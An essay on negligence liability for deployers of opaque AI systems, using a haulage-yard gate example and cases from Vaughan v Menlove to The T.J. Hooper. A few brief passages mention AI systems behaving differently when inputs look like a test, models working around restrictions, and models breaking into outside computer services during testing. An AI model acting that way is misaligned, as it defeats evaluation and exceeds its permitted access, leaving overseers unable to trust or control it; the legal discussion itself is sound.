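# How much a deployer must understand an opaque AI system to avoid negligence

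## Negligence and opaque systems

Negligence is the branch of tort law under which people who cause harm by failing to take reasonable care must compensate those they harm. Judges in the United States and in England and Wales made most of this law case by case, and they apply it to new technologies without waiting for a legislature. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that, for now, much of the job of governing advanced AI falls to tort law. Negligence is awkward to apply to AI because reasonable care depends on what a person knew or should have found out, and nobody, including the makers, can fully explain why a modern AI system produces the outputs it does.

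Suppose a haulage firm installs an AI system that monitors the cameras at its yard gate and turns a light green when the road outside is clear. The system gives some 9,000 signals over three months of trials and makes no mistakes. Then one wet evening the light goes green while a cyclist is passing, and a driver pulls out and hits her, breaking her leg. Neither the firm nor the company that built the system can work out what went wrong inside it. Whether the firm must compensate her depends largely on how much it had to know about the system before relying on it.

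The firm is the deployer because it used the system in its own work. The company that trained the system is the developer, and the driver who obeyed the light is the individual user. An AI laboratory that runs its own model is both developer and deployer. Each party can find out different things. The developer can run the system on millions of test inputs, the firm knows its gate and the local weather, and the driver sees the light and has a second or two to react. An employer is generally liable for its employees' carelessness at work, so if the driver should have looked, the firm is probably liable for that too.

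Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, argues against treating faults in AI tools that assist human decisions as the manufacturer's responsibility alone. His reasoning is that we expect a doctor to understand her instruments well enough to use them with care, and that buying a more sophisticated computer should not relieve her of that duty.

### Where the dispute falls

The cyclist has to prove that the firm owed her a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach in fact caused her injury, that the injury falls within the scope of the firm's liability, and that she suffered harm of a kind courts compensate. American lawyers usually call the scope question "proximate cause" and English lawyers call it "remoteness".

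Duty is seldom hard to establish when someone has been physically injured. The American Law Institute's Restatements of Torts summarize the common law, and American judges cite them frequently, though they are not binding. Under section 7 of the third Restatement, courts presume a duty wherever someone's conduct creates a risk of physical harm, as Stapleton (2009) notes. Foreseeability can narrow that duty. A judgment in CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability* confines it to risks that the defendant could reasonably foresee. People on the road outside a lorry yard are highly foreseeable victims. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, sees more room for a "no duty" argument where a free AI service injures a distant person whom nobody had in mind when it was released.

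Foreseeability also matters to the scope of liability, where it helps the defendant less than one might expect. Choi writes that the precise manner of the injury does not matter so long as the general nature of the harm was foreseeable. Choi is also unpersuaded that an unpredictable model is an independent actor that breaks the chain of causation. The haulage firm could foresee that a wrong green light might cause a lorry to hit somebody, even if it could not foresee that the system would go wrong in drizzle at dusk.

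Foreseeability matters much more at the breach stage, because how much precaution was reasonable depends on how likely failure seemed beforehand. Selbst expects many injured people to lose at this point, since AI errors may be impossible to anticipate. CALI's *Negligence* describes a practical method, which is to look for a precaution that the defendant could have taken and did not. Testing the system in the rain would be such a precaution, but the complaint that a firm did not understand its AI is too general to identify one.

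To prove causation, the cyclist must rely on the same precaution she used to prove breach. She must show that a rain trial would have led the firm to do something that would have prevented her injury. If the system errs in the wet once in a million signals, a week of rain trials would almost certainly have missed the error, so she could prove breach and still lose.

Courts never reach the question of carelessness for much of the loss that AI causes. If the system had only delayed the firm's lorries and cost it money, the firm would rely on its contract with the developer. American courts often dismiss negligence claims for purely economic loss, reasoning that the parties can allocate such risks by agreement, though Choi records exceptions for professional malpractice and data breaches, and a minority of courts that are more willing to allow these claims. English courts are also wary of them.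 Negligence matters most to outsiders like the cyclist, who agreed to nothing, never saw the developer's warnings, and had no chance to bargain or refuse.

### What the law takes a person to know

Honest ignorance has been a weak defence to negligence since at least 1837, when the Court of Common Pleas in London decided *Vaughan v. Menlove* (reprinted in Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard*). Menlove had built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. Over five weeks people repeatedly warned him that it might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. The hay heated, caught fire and burned the cottages down. His lawyer argued that a man who honestly uses his best judgment has done all he can. The judges rejected this because a standard that varied with each person's judgment would be no rule at all, and they measured Menlove against a man of ordinary prudence. Chief Justice Tindal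 added that it was "well known" that carelessly stacked hay ferments and takes fire, but the court did not expect Menlove to explain fermentation.

The second Restatement, of 1965, has the fullest rules on knowledge. Section 289, which the Supreme Court of Wyoming quoted in full in *Cervelli v. Graves* (1983), requires a person to recognise a risk if a reasonable person would do so while exercising two sets of qualities. The first is the attention, memory, knowledge, intelligence and judgment that a reasonable person would have. This sets a minimum standard and gives rise to constructive knowledge, meaning facts that courts treat a defendant as knowing because a reasonable person would have known them or found them out. The second is any superior qualities that "the actor himself has", which raises the standard for those who know more.

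*Cervelli* illustrates the second part. An experienced cement-truck driver who had taken a defensive-driving course tried to pass a swerving pickup on black ice and hit it. The trial judge told the jury that the reasonable person is not "the exceptionally skillful one", and the jury found no negligence. The Supreme Court of Wyoming reversed because the jury might have thought it had to ignore what this driver knew. But the court refused to hold professional truck drivers as a class to a higher standard. Choi writes that racing drivers and newly licensed teenagers face the same test, which is right about the class but leaves out the individual's actual skill. According to Jotwell, the third Restatement also counts above-average skills and knowledge among the circumstances to consider. So a haulage firm does not owe more care merely because it has gone into technology, but if its engineers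 have seen the light turn green at the wrong moment, it must act as a reasonable firm with that knowledge would.

Section 290 deals with the general knowledge that everyone must bring. A comment on a neighbouring section refers back to it and covers how people and animals tend to behave and how natural forces ordinarily work in the place concerned. Recreation Law's *Restatement 2d of Torts, § 302* (2020) reproduces the comment. In *Rosenthal v. Hill Top Riding Academy* (1961), the Minnesota Supreme Court applied the same section of the first Restatement to a rented horse. A 17-year-old with little experience was riding the gentle twelve-year-old horse near nightfall when it jumped into the road in front of a motor scooter, whose rider later died. The trial judge directed a verdict for the stable, but the Supreme Court sent the case back for a jury because a reasonable person knows that even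 gentle horses may fear scooters, want to get home at the end of the day and become restless as it gets dark. The stable's own rule against horses on the road at dusk probably weakened its case.

The law can expect people to know facts that they would learn only by checking. In *Delair v. McAdoo* (1936), a Supreme Court of Pennsylvania case, the defendant's rear tyre burst as he was overtaking, and his car swerved into the plaintiff's. According to Casebriefs' summary, the rule is that drivers must know the condition of any part that may become dangerous, where a reasonable inspection would reveal it. The duty to inspect has a limit. Under a North Carolina jury instruction, the UNC School of Government's *Brakes*, the driver "is not an insurer" against a defect that was unknown and that proper inspection would not have disclosed. Holding the driver liable even then would be strict liability,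 which needs no proof of carelessness. Choi would similarly require people who build AI models to know the techniques in common use, but not research so new that few practitioners have adopted it.

Sections 299 and 300 concern what an activity requires rather than what a person knows. Under section 299, an act can be negligent because the actor lacks the competence that a reasonable person would see as necessary to do it safely. Section 300 covers failure to prepare, including failure to inspect. In *Sothoron v. West* (1942), a Maryland court applied the first Restatement's version of section 300 to a driver who blamed her brakes but offered no evidence that she had ever had them inspected. The court quoted a comment that places the negligence "in his act of using the defective instrument without adequate inspection", not in the failure to inspect itself.

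Failing to understand an opaque AI system harms nobody if the system is never used. The careless act, if there is one, is relying on the system without understanding it. A firm that cannot evaluate its gate system can still hire someone who can, keep a person at the gate, or not use the system.

The rules also give deployers an incentive not to investigate their systems, because whatever a deployer discovers becomes actual knowledge that a court will hold against it. Ramakrishnan worries that the prospect of liability may likewise discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. Constructive knowledge counters this incentive by treating a deployer as if it knew what a reasonable investigation would have revealed. How well this works depends on how much investigation judges and juries require.

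### The price of finding out

The best-known answer to how much care negligence law requires comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. The case concerned the *Anna C*, a barge moored with a load of flour in the crowded wartime harbour. Her attendant went ashore at five in the afternoon. About twenty-one hours later, a tug's crew shifting lines nearby set a tier of barges adrift, and a tanker's propeller holed the *Anna C* below the waterline. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether her owner was partly to blame for the sinking because nobody was aboard.

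Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is careless if

B < P × L.

Hand held that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during daytime working hours, because the harbour was so busy and the days were so short. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand did not claim to state a general rule, and he said that an attendant must be free to leave the barge at times.

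People usually read the case for its formula, but the precaution the owner failed to take is just as interesting here, because it would have provided information. The attendant could not have stopped the tier from breaking loose, but he could have gone below, seen the leak and called for help. Two tugs with pumps were close enough to keep the barge afloat.

Finding things out is thus a precaution like any other, with a cost to set against the harm it might avert. Hand's formula extends to it without much strain. Say there is a 5% chance that the gate system has a serious fault in the rain. If the fault exists, the expected harm is £2 million a year, and a guard at the gate in wet weather, for £200,000, would prevent it. With no further information the expected harm is 5% of £2 million, or £100,000. That is less than the guard costs, so the firm may reasonably do without one. Now add a rain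 trial that costs £20,000 and would catch the fault, if it exists, four times in five. The trial has a 4% chance of exposing a fault, and each time it does the firm can spend £200,000 to avert £2 million of harm, a net saving of £1.8 million. Four per cent of that is £72,000, well above the cost of the trial. The firm was right not to post a guard and wrong not to run the trial. In symbols, with q for the chance that the fault exists, d for the chance that the test detects it and T for the cost of the test, testing is due when

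T < q × d × (PL − B),

where P is now the probability of harm given the fault.

Juries do not do this calculation, and a figure like the 5% is hard to defend for a system nobody understands. The third Restatement, quoted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, keeps Hand's three factors but uses the terms "foreseeable likelihood" and "foreseeable severity" of harm. A court therefore considers what a reasonable person could have estimated beforehand, including what that person would have learned about how similar systems fail. Following industry practice is evidence of care, but it is not conclusive.

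### Knowing what a system does and knowing why

The stable had to know that horses shy at scooters, and Menlove had to know that damp hay can catch fire. This is knowledge of behaviour, which covers what a thing does, how often it goes wrong, and in what conditions. Knowledge of mechanism is knowing how it produces the result. These cases suggest that negligence law has long needed only knowledge of behaviour. If that carries over to AI, a deployer cannot excuse itself by pointing out that the system is a black box, but it is not careless simply for using one.

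The mechanism behind an AI system's output is very hard to explain. When ordinary software fails, a programmer can often find the line of code responsible. Ramakrishnan describes a modern AI model as a complex mathematical function from inputs to outputs that developers derive from data. They do not write this function line by line. Instead, a training process adjusts billions of numbers in small steps until the outputs score well. The developer can read every number but cannot reliably translate them into reasons, because a single output depends on a great many of them together and researchers can so far trace only parts of the computation. The model's own explanation is just another output, which may not match what happened inside. The deployer usually knows even less than the developer, who often keeps the model's numbers and training data secret.

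Understanding a system's mechanism is useful because it lets people predict how the system will behave in untested conditions. An engineer who understands a bridge can calculate its response to a load it has never carried. Someone who knows only how a system has behaved can draw conclusions only about the conditions already observed, and the amount of data limits even those. The firm's trial produced 9,000 signals without a fault. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, no failures in n independent trials rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n, which here is one in 3,000. At a hundred signals a day, that still allows about one wrong green light a month. This bound applies only to conditions like those of the trial, so if the three months were dry, the firm has learned very little about how the system behaves in rain. Opacity makes knowledge of behaviour more expensive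 to get and quicker to go out of date, which affects the size of T but has little bearing on whether the firm needed the knowledge.

A deployer can know some aspects of a system's behaviour without knowing others. Trials and sales material mostly deal with capabilities, the tasks a system can do. Capabilities matter to safety as well as to value. An AI agent, for example, takes actions such as running commands with little human direction, and a firm that underestimates what the agent can do may give it access that the firm would never knowingly have given. A failure mode is a recognisable way of going wrong, such as inventing sources or failing to detect cyclists in wet weather. Once a failure mode is widely known, it resembles the horse's fear of scooters, and a deployer will struggle to plead ignorance of it.

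Hidden behaviours are a harder case. A system is disposed to show them in some conditions, but ordinary testing does not reveal them. The conditions may never arise in a test, or the system may behave differently when its inputs look like a test. The closest analogy in older law is a brake defect that no proper inspection would disclose, which suggests that a deployer is not at fault if it had no reason to suspect the behaviour. Menlove could not see inside his haystack, but he was at fault because he had five weeks of warnings. A deployer has also been warned if it has read in the developer's own report that a model sometimes works around restrictions, even if no one can say when the model will do so. The deployer may then have to limit what the system can access, because it could not learn enough from any test it could afford.

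## A boiler explosion and reliance on the maker

In the 1860s the Saratoga Paper Company ran a mill in Schuylerville, New York. According to the New York Supreme Court's 1868 ruling in *Losee v. Buchanan*, the company boiled straw for paper in a very large rotary iron boiler, and a row of buildings stood beside the mill. After about three months' use, the boiler exploded, flew onto the land of a neighbour, Harvey Losee, and damaged his property. Losee's lawyers also tried to show that it had killed two people as it passed through a house, but the trial judge excluded the evidence as immaterial.

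Losee sued the company, two directors who ran it, Coe Buchanan and Daniel Bullard, and the boiler's makers, the Clutes. At the first trial, the judge dismissed the claim against the makers and held the other defendants liable whether or not they had been negligent. An appeal court ordered a second trial, at which Losee had to prove negligence. The jury found the company negligent and cleared the two directors. Losee argued that the directors should be liable even without proof of negligence, but New York's highest court rejected that argument in *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873). Lawyers remember the case for protecting careful users of boilers.

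Losee had argued that the boiler's landing on his property was a trespass like any other. Earl, who wrote the judgment, answered that the older cases involved damage that followed necessarily from what the defendant was doing. He treated a canal company's blasting of rock onto a neighbour's house as equivalent to throwing the rock by hand, whereas the boiler explosion was an accident. Earl also reasoned more broadly that society needs factories, dams and railroads, and that neighbours who suffer unavoidable damage from them are compensated by the general good and by their own right to install the same machines.

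That argument is stronger between two mill owners than between a mill owner and a householder. The cyclist outside the haulage firm's yard will probably never run an AI gate system, so she gets only her share of the general good.

### What the boiler's users had to know

The trial judge had told the jury that the users had to take the care that ordinarily prudent people would take when running such a boiler in such a business. The suspected flaw in the boiler's head, or end plate, was a "cold shut", a seam in cast metal where two molten streams have met without fusing. The users were liable for flaws they knew about, but not for a cold shut they could not have found by examining the boiler or "by the application of known tests". Earl took this to mean that they were liable for any defect they "knew or ought to have known" about, where "ought to have known" refers to constructive knowledge.

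The users did have warnings, since the boiler had leaked and an earlier head had failed. The judge told the jury that a cold shut in the first head was no evidence of one in the second. That seems generous to the defendants, because a flaw in one casting is a good reason to inspect its replacement more carefully. Earl conceded that some of the judge's instructions deserved criticism but thought the instructions as a whole were fair.

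The company's engineer, Goddard, had responded to the leak by lowering the steam pressure from 120 to 110. If Goddard told Bullard that this made the boiler safe, and Bullard believed him and acted on the advice, Bullard was not personally liable. A manager who knew little about boilers could thus take reasonable care by listening to someone who knew more. The company could not excuse itself in the same way, because Goddard was its agent and it was responsible for the quality of his judgment.

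Losee also wanted the judge to tell the jury that buying from reputable manufacturers was no excuse. The judge refused, and Earl agreed with the refusal. The users were entitled to rely to some extent on the makers' skill and integrity, but the purchase was only one fact for the jury to weigh and "not of itself a conclusive justification".

### The stranger and the careless maker

The New York Court of Appeals ruled on the makers' liability the same day, in *Losee v. Clute*. There was evidence that the makers, the Clutes, had built the boiler badly and from poor iron, and that they knew it would stand among houses and shops. The court assumed this was true and still dismissed the claim. It held that once the paper company had tested the boiler to its satisfaction and accepted it, the makers had no further control over it and owed Losee nothing. In an earlier appeal, *Losee v. Saratoga Paper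 Co*, the judge had thought that the makers might be liable to the company that employed them, but not to others the boiler injured.

Suppose, then, that a maker carelessly leaves a flaw in a boiler that no known test would reveal. The user is not liable because it could not have found the flaw, and the maker is not liable because it owes strangers no duty. The injured neighbour bears the whole loss even though the maker was careless. Losee avoided this result only because the jury also blamed the company.

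New York's courts moved away from this position gradually. The New York Appellate Division (1908) contrasted a roller likely to injure only one person with scaffolds, elevators and a toboggan slide, which could injure many. The decisive change came in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916). Donald MacPherson was driving a Buick he had bought from a dealer when a wheel made of defective wood collapsed and he was thrown out. Judge Cardozo held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to people other than its immediate buyer if the product will be dangerous when carelessly made and the manufacturer knows that others will use it without new tests. Cardozo confined *Losee v. Clute* to its facts, one of which was that the Clutes knew theirs would not be the final test of the boiler.

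Buick's second defence was that it had bought the wheel from a reputable supplier. The dissenting judge pointed out that the supplier had furnished 80,000 wheels and none had previously proved to be made of defective wood. Cardozo rejected the defence because a company that sells a finished car must put the parts through "ordinary and simple tests", and there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have exposed the bad wood. The amount of inspection required depends on the danger. Cardozo also distinguished Buick from a mere dealer in cars, which matters for AI because a firm that builds a product on a bought-in model and offers it to customers is much like Buick, while a firm that buys a finished system for its own yard is closer to the paper company.

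### Tools that looked sound

English judges considered the ordinary business user in *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959). Davie, a maintenance fitter, was hammering a drift (a tapered metal bar) when a chip flew off and blinded him in one eye. The manufacturers had carelessly made the steel too hard. His employer had bought the tool from a reputable supplier, and no reasonable inspection by the employer would have revealed the fault. The House of Lords held that the employer had taken reasonable care and was not liable for the manufacturers' carelessness.

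An employer's duty could be demanding in other respects. In *Jones v. Yeager* (1872), the US Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Missouri required owners of steam machinery to take care "proportioned to the danger" to keep it sound for their employees. But greater care does not help when careful people cannot find the flaw.

Parliament reversed the result in *Davie* ten years later with the Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969. If a defect in work equipment injures an employee, and the defect is wholly or partly a third party's fault, the law treats the employer as negligent too. The employee does not have to identify the third party, and the employer can try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. If the gate system's false green light injured the haulage firm's own driver, the Act might help the driver, though lawyers could argue about whether software counts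 as equipment. It would not help the cyclist, who is not an employee, and it would not help the driver if nobody had been careless in building the system, because the Act still requires a third party to be at fault.

These cases support a reasonably clear rule. A user may rely on a reputable supplier for defects that the user could not have found with the tests expected of someone in its position, unless something has put the user on notice. A firm that sells the item on as part of its own product has to test more.

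Buyers could sensibly rely on boiler makers, who knew things the buyers could not easily find out, such as the quality of the iron. A firm can rely on an AI developer's test results for the same reason. But the developer's reputation is almost no evidence about a mechanism that the developer does not understand, or about how the system behaves at the firm's own gate in the rain. If the developer has published a warning about wet weather, buying from a good developer makes the firm's position worse, because the warning gave the firm notice.

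### Liability without carelessness

Losee's lawyers cited *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), an English case with a rule more favourable to him. The defendants had built a reservoir over old mine shafts that they did not know about. When they filled it, the water burst down the shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. Mr Justice Blackburn held that people who bring onto their land something likely to do harm if it escapes are liable for that harm, however careful they have been, and the House of Lords affirmed the decision. Earl refused to follow it because American courts required proof of negligence when dams burst and fires spread.

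Blackburn had reasoned largely from the rules on escaping animals, but Earl thought those rules rested on fault, because owners know that cattle stray and that wild beasts are savage. The owner of a tame animal is liable for a vice unusual in such animals only if the owner knows that this one has it. An AI system with a hidden behaviour is more like that animal than like a boiler, and on Earl's view its owner would not be liable until the first sign of the behaviour.

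English judges have since narrowed *Rylands*. It now requires an extraordinary and unusual use of land and a foreseeable kind of damage, and it does not cover personal injury, so the cyclist could not use it. American law instead developed strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour's blasting and pet tiger, where the victim can expect compensation even if the neighbour took reasonable precautions.

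Section 520 of the second Restatement lists six factors for identifying such activities, including the degree of risk, whether reasonable care can eliminate it, and how common the activity is. Section 20 of the third Restatement reduces the test to two requirements:

- The activity creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.
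- The activity is not in common usage.

Common usage was only one factor in the older test, but Ramakrishnan notes that it is now an absolute bar. Driving kills many people, yet it cannot be abnormally dangerous because so many people drive. The exception partly preserves Earl's idea that people must put up with risks they also impose on others.

How these rules apply to AI depends on who is being sued. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, considers treating both the training and the deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. Few organisations can train such a model, so developers currently have difficulty arguing that training is in common usage, though Ramakrishnan expects this to change as dangerous capabilities spread. Developers can also argue that courts have generally refused to impose liability for abnormally dangerous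 activities on people who sell or distribute dangerous things rather than use them. An Oregon court took this view of handguns in *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985).

A deployer is a user, so it cannot make the second argument. But ordinary business use of AI is so widespread that the common-usage exception will usually protect it. The outcome then depends largely on how a court describes the activity. "Using AI" is common, but "letting an AI agent operate a chemical plant unsupervised" is not and might well qualify. A lorry-yard gate probably fails the first requirement anyway, because a guard or a barrier would remove most of the danger.

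Porcaro (2026) goes further in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, written after OpenAI's models broke into outside computer services during testing. Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and the user running it might be jointly liable, so that a victim could recover the full loss from either. Porcaro admits that the claim would be far from certain to succeed, because the doctrine has traditionally covered injuries and property damage, not stolen data.

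### Failures that no precaution would prevent

The case for strict liability is strongest where negligence law seems to offer no remedy. Weil makes this argument in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a manuscript of July 2026 that Ramakrishnan quotes and answers. In Weil's account, courts in negligence cases consider whether the defendant should have added a precaution to an activity, but not whether the defendant should have undertaken the activity at all. When an AI failure comes from behaviour that emerges in training and that current science can neither predict nor prevent, a court cannot name a missing precaution, and the developer is not liable however dangerous the model was.

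Economists describe this as the difference between the level of care and the level of activity. Suppose a lorry driver takes a longer route to the shops because it is prettier. The extra miles put more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury find the driver negligent for driving them. Under strict liability, the driver would pay for any accident on the extra miles and so would have a reason to consider that risk before setting out.

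The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill that would write strict liability into state law. The Institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The bill would declare the development and release of the most powerful AI models an abnormally dangerous activity, which would settle the argument about common usage. It covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in a training run, and it applies only to catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The developer could not defend itself by showing that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

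Ramakrishnan denies that negligence has the limit Weil describes. One can describe releasing a model with a large residual risk as too much activity, or just as naturally as too little care in releasing models. Even if it is a question of activity, courts can find people negligent for doing something they cannot do safely.

Ramakrishnan cites two cases for this. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of a ground and it struck a woman in the road. Lord Reid said that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

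The two cases establish the principle, but they don't show that such claims will often succeed. The cricket club won in *Bolton* because balls had left the ground only about six times in thirty years, and the House of Lords thought the risk too small to require action. The standard in *Lance* is very hard to meet for a product that helps some of its users, and a general-purpose AI model helps a great many users.

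Ramakrishnan's better evidence is how defendants behave. Ramakrishnan looked for lawsuits over dangerous behaviour by AI models and found none in which the developer pleaded that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers said instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. A developer that told a jury it had released a dangerous product because it had no way to make the product safe would invite punitive damages. Social norms also matter, because people accept the risks of a scenic drive but not the release of an AI model that may do serious harm. Ramakrishnan would also let a jury infer carelessness from some malfunctions, which would make the missing precaution less of an obstacle to a negligence claim.

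Another objection to strict liability is that it gives a company too little incentive to prevent harms larger than it can pay for. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets that might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. A basic safety programme costing $10 million would cut the risk from 2% to 1%, a $50 million advanced programme would cut it to 0.5%, and a $200 million comprehensive one would cut it to 0.1%. Under strict liability, the company can lose only its $5 billion. Moving from the basic programme to the advanced one would cost it another $40 million but reduce its own expected loss by only $25 million (0.5% of $5 billion). A selfish company would therefore stay with the basic programme, even though the upgrade would reduce the expected harm to everyone else by about $1 billion.

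Negligence can do better because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, adopting it removes the $50 million of expected liability that remains under the basic programme, so the extra $40 million is worth spending. But if courts demand the comprehensive programme, as a strict comparison of costs and harms would require, complying costs an extra $190 million to avoid the same $50 million, and the selfish company goes back to the basic programme. On these figures, negligence improves matters only if courts ask for less than the ideal amount of care. Neither rule adequately guards against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company responsible.

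### Moving the argument to deployers

Weil's difficulty is much smaller for a deployer than for a developer. A developer that cannot train a dangerous behaviour out of its model can do little except restrict or withhold the model, whereas a deployer can often prevent the harm even if it cannot prevent the behaviour. The haulage firm cannot stop its system from turning the light green at the wrong moment, but it can install a mirror, put a guard at the gate, or tell drivers to stop and look. The cyclist can point to any of these as the missing precaution without explaining what went wrong inside the system, and the firm can then argue about its cost under the *Carroll Towing* formula.

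Lord Reid's remark also fits deployers especially well because it was about a particular ground. Cricket may be reasonable in general but unreasonable beside a busy road. A developer releasing a general-purpose model has to consider thousands of uses, most of them harmless, whereas a deployer has chosen one place and one task and can ask whether the remaining risk is tolerable there. If no affordable precaution makes an AI gate signal safe on a road full of cyclists, reasonable care means not using it there.

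Other parts of Ramakrishnan's case are weaker when applied to deployers. One of its main objections to strict liability is that AI models benefit many people who never pay the developer, so making developers bear every cost would discourage useful releases. The haulage firm, by contrast, keeps most of the benefit of its gate system, through faster departures and lower wages. A hospital using AI to diagnose rare diseases could more plausibly argue that it benefits others. Social norms may favour deployers more than developers, since buying business software is ordinary and a jury may sympathise with a small firm that trusted a famous supplier.

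A deployer can also create the danger by altering the system. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly retrains a model to diagnose rare diseases, so that a patient receives the wrong diagnosis. The university may properly be liable, but the developer should not be unless it had reason to expect such carelessness. The university cannot rely on the developer's tests, because they were done before the model was retrained.

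The model bill largely treats deployers as *Losee v. Buchanan* treated the paper company. In its summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute complains that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms with little ability to test or fix the underlying model. The bill therefore exempts independent deployers from its strict liability and cancels any contract term that would make them reimburse a developer for that liability. But it expressly preserves every other claim, including negligence, so a deployer that ignored warnings before a catastrophe could still have to pay. The bill doesn't change the law for ordinary accidents like the cyclist's, which fall far below its thresholds.

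Politicians disagree about whether users should share liability. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. By contrast, Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes senators of both parties who want civil and criminal liability for both the users and the makers of advanced models. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a new Colorado law on discrimination by automated decision systems divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to how much each was to blame.

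Shifting more of the cost to developers could also change who the deployers are. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. A developer that must pay for accidents at the gate has a reason to run the system there itself, which would make it the deployer too. It could then no longer claim not to know how the system behaves there in the rain.

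## Radio and radar at sea

The users of the Saratoga boiler had to apply the "known tests" of their day. It is harder to say what care requires when a better way of detecting danger is new and part of the trade does not use it. Tug owners on the American east coast faced this situation in March 1928, when a cheap radio receiver could pick up the government's weather forecasts.

Two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, left Virginia for the north, each towing three barges of coal. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. The next day a gale caught them near Atlantic City, and the last barge in each tow sprang a leak and later sank. Four other tugs on the same route had gone into the breakwater. Three of their masters testified, and all three had received radio forecasts on 8 March. The morning broadcast from Arlington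 predicted increasing easterly winds, and the evening one predicted "fresh to strong" winds. The masters of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* heard neither broadcast because their radios did not work. The sets were the masters' own, and one was home-made.

In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp*, the trial judge, Coxe, found that the sky and the barometer had given the masters no good reason to stop. The tugs were therefore negligent only if they should have had working radios, and Coxe held that they should. Causation was fairly easy to prove, because the master of the *Montrose* said he "certainly" would have sheltered if he had received the forecasts. The barges were also in poor condition, so their owner had to bear part of the loss.

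Learned Hand, who later wrote the *Carroll Towing* judgment, upheld the decision for the Second Circuit in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). He reasoned that a suitable receiver cost little, was reasonably reliable if maintained, and warned of dangers that a tug's crew could learn about "in no other way". The tugs' owner argued that the industry had not yet generally adopted radios. Hand answered that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but that courts must ultimately decide what care requires because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

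The masters needed to know only that the forecasts were good enough for careful sailors to act on, which is knowledge of the forecasts' behaviour rather than of how forecasters produced them.

### What the custom was

Hand wrote that there was "no custom at all", since some tugs had radios and some did not, and that where some people had thought a device necessary, the court could at least call the others "too slack". Coxe had gone further, concluding that the use of radios amounted "almost to a universal practice", after a master from another company testified that 90% of coastwise tugs carried them. The judgments therefore do not support lawyers' frequent citation of the case as one in which a court condemned the practice of an entire industry. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) describes the case this way and says the custom was not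 to have radios.

Richard Epstein challenged the usual account on this ground in *The Path to the T. J. Hooper* (1992). If nearly every tug had a radio, the owner of the *Hooper* had fallen below the custom of the trade. A court could then hold it liable without overriding any custom, and Hand's best-known sentences were unnecessary to the result.

The two judges may have disagreed partly because they were counting different things. Many of the radios belonged to the masters, and Hand noted that only one company supplied them to its tugs. Masters could have had a custom of carrying radios even if owners had no custom of providing them. That does not explain why Hand found no custom at all, though the 90% figure came from a single witness. Epstein's criticism weakens the case as an example of a court condemning a whole trade, but judges have adopted Hand's principle anyway. In *Berretta v.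 Tug Vivian Roehrig, LLC*, the court repeated that following industry standards is not a complete defence to negligence.

The tugs' owner had neither supplied nor supervised the masters' private radios, which Hand described as "partly a toy". An employer is in a similar position when employees use their own AI accounts at work. It gets some of the benefit without checking whether the tool is any good.

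### Radar in fog

By the 1960s many ships carried radar, but some crews used it poorly. The Court of Appeal's *The Lady Gwendolen* (1965) concerned a ship owned by a brewing company. According to the CML CMI Database, its master took the ship up the Crosby channel towards Liverpool at full speed in dense fog, relying on radar but only glancing at it occasionally. The ship struck and sank the anchored *Freshfield*.

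The master admitted that without radar he would have anchored outside the channel. Having radar led him to make a trip that was safe only if someone watched the screen properly. A single radar echo shows where an object is at one moment. To find out whether it is moving and whether its course will cross the ship's, someone has to keep watching and plot its successive positions. Other crews made similar mistakes in *The British Aviator*, decided the same year. The CML CMI Database records that both colliding ships had gone too fast in fog, made poor use of their radar and failed to plot courses.

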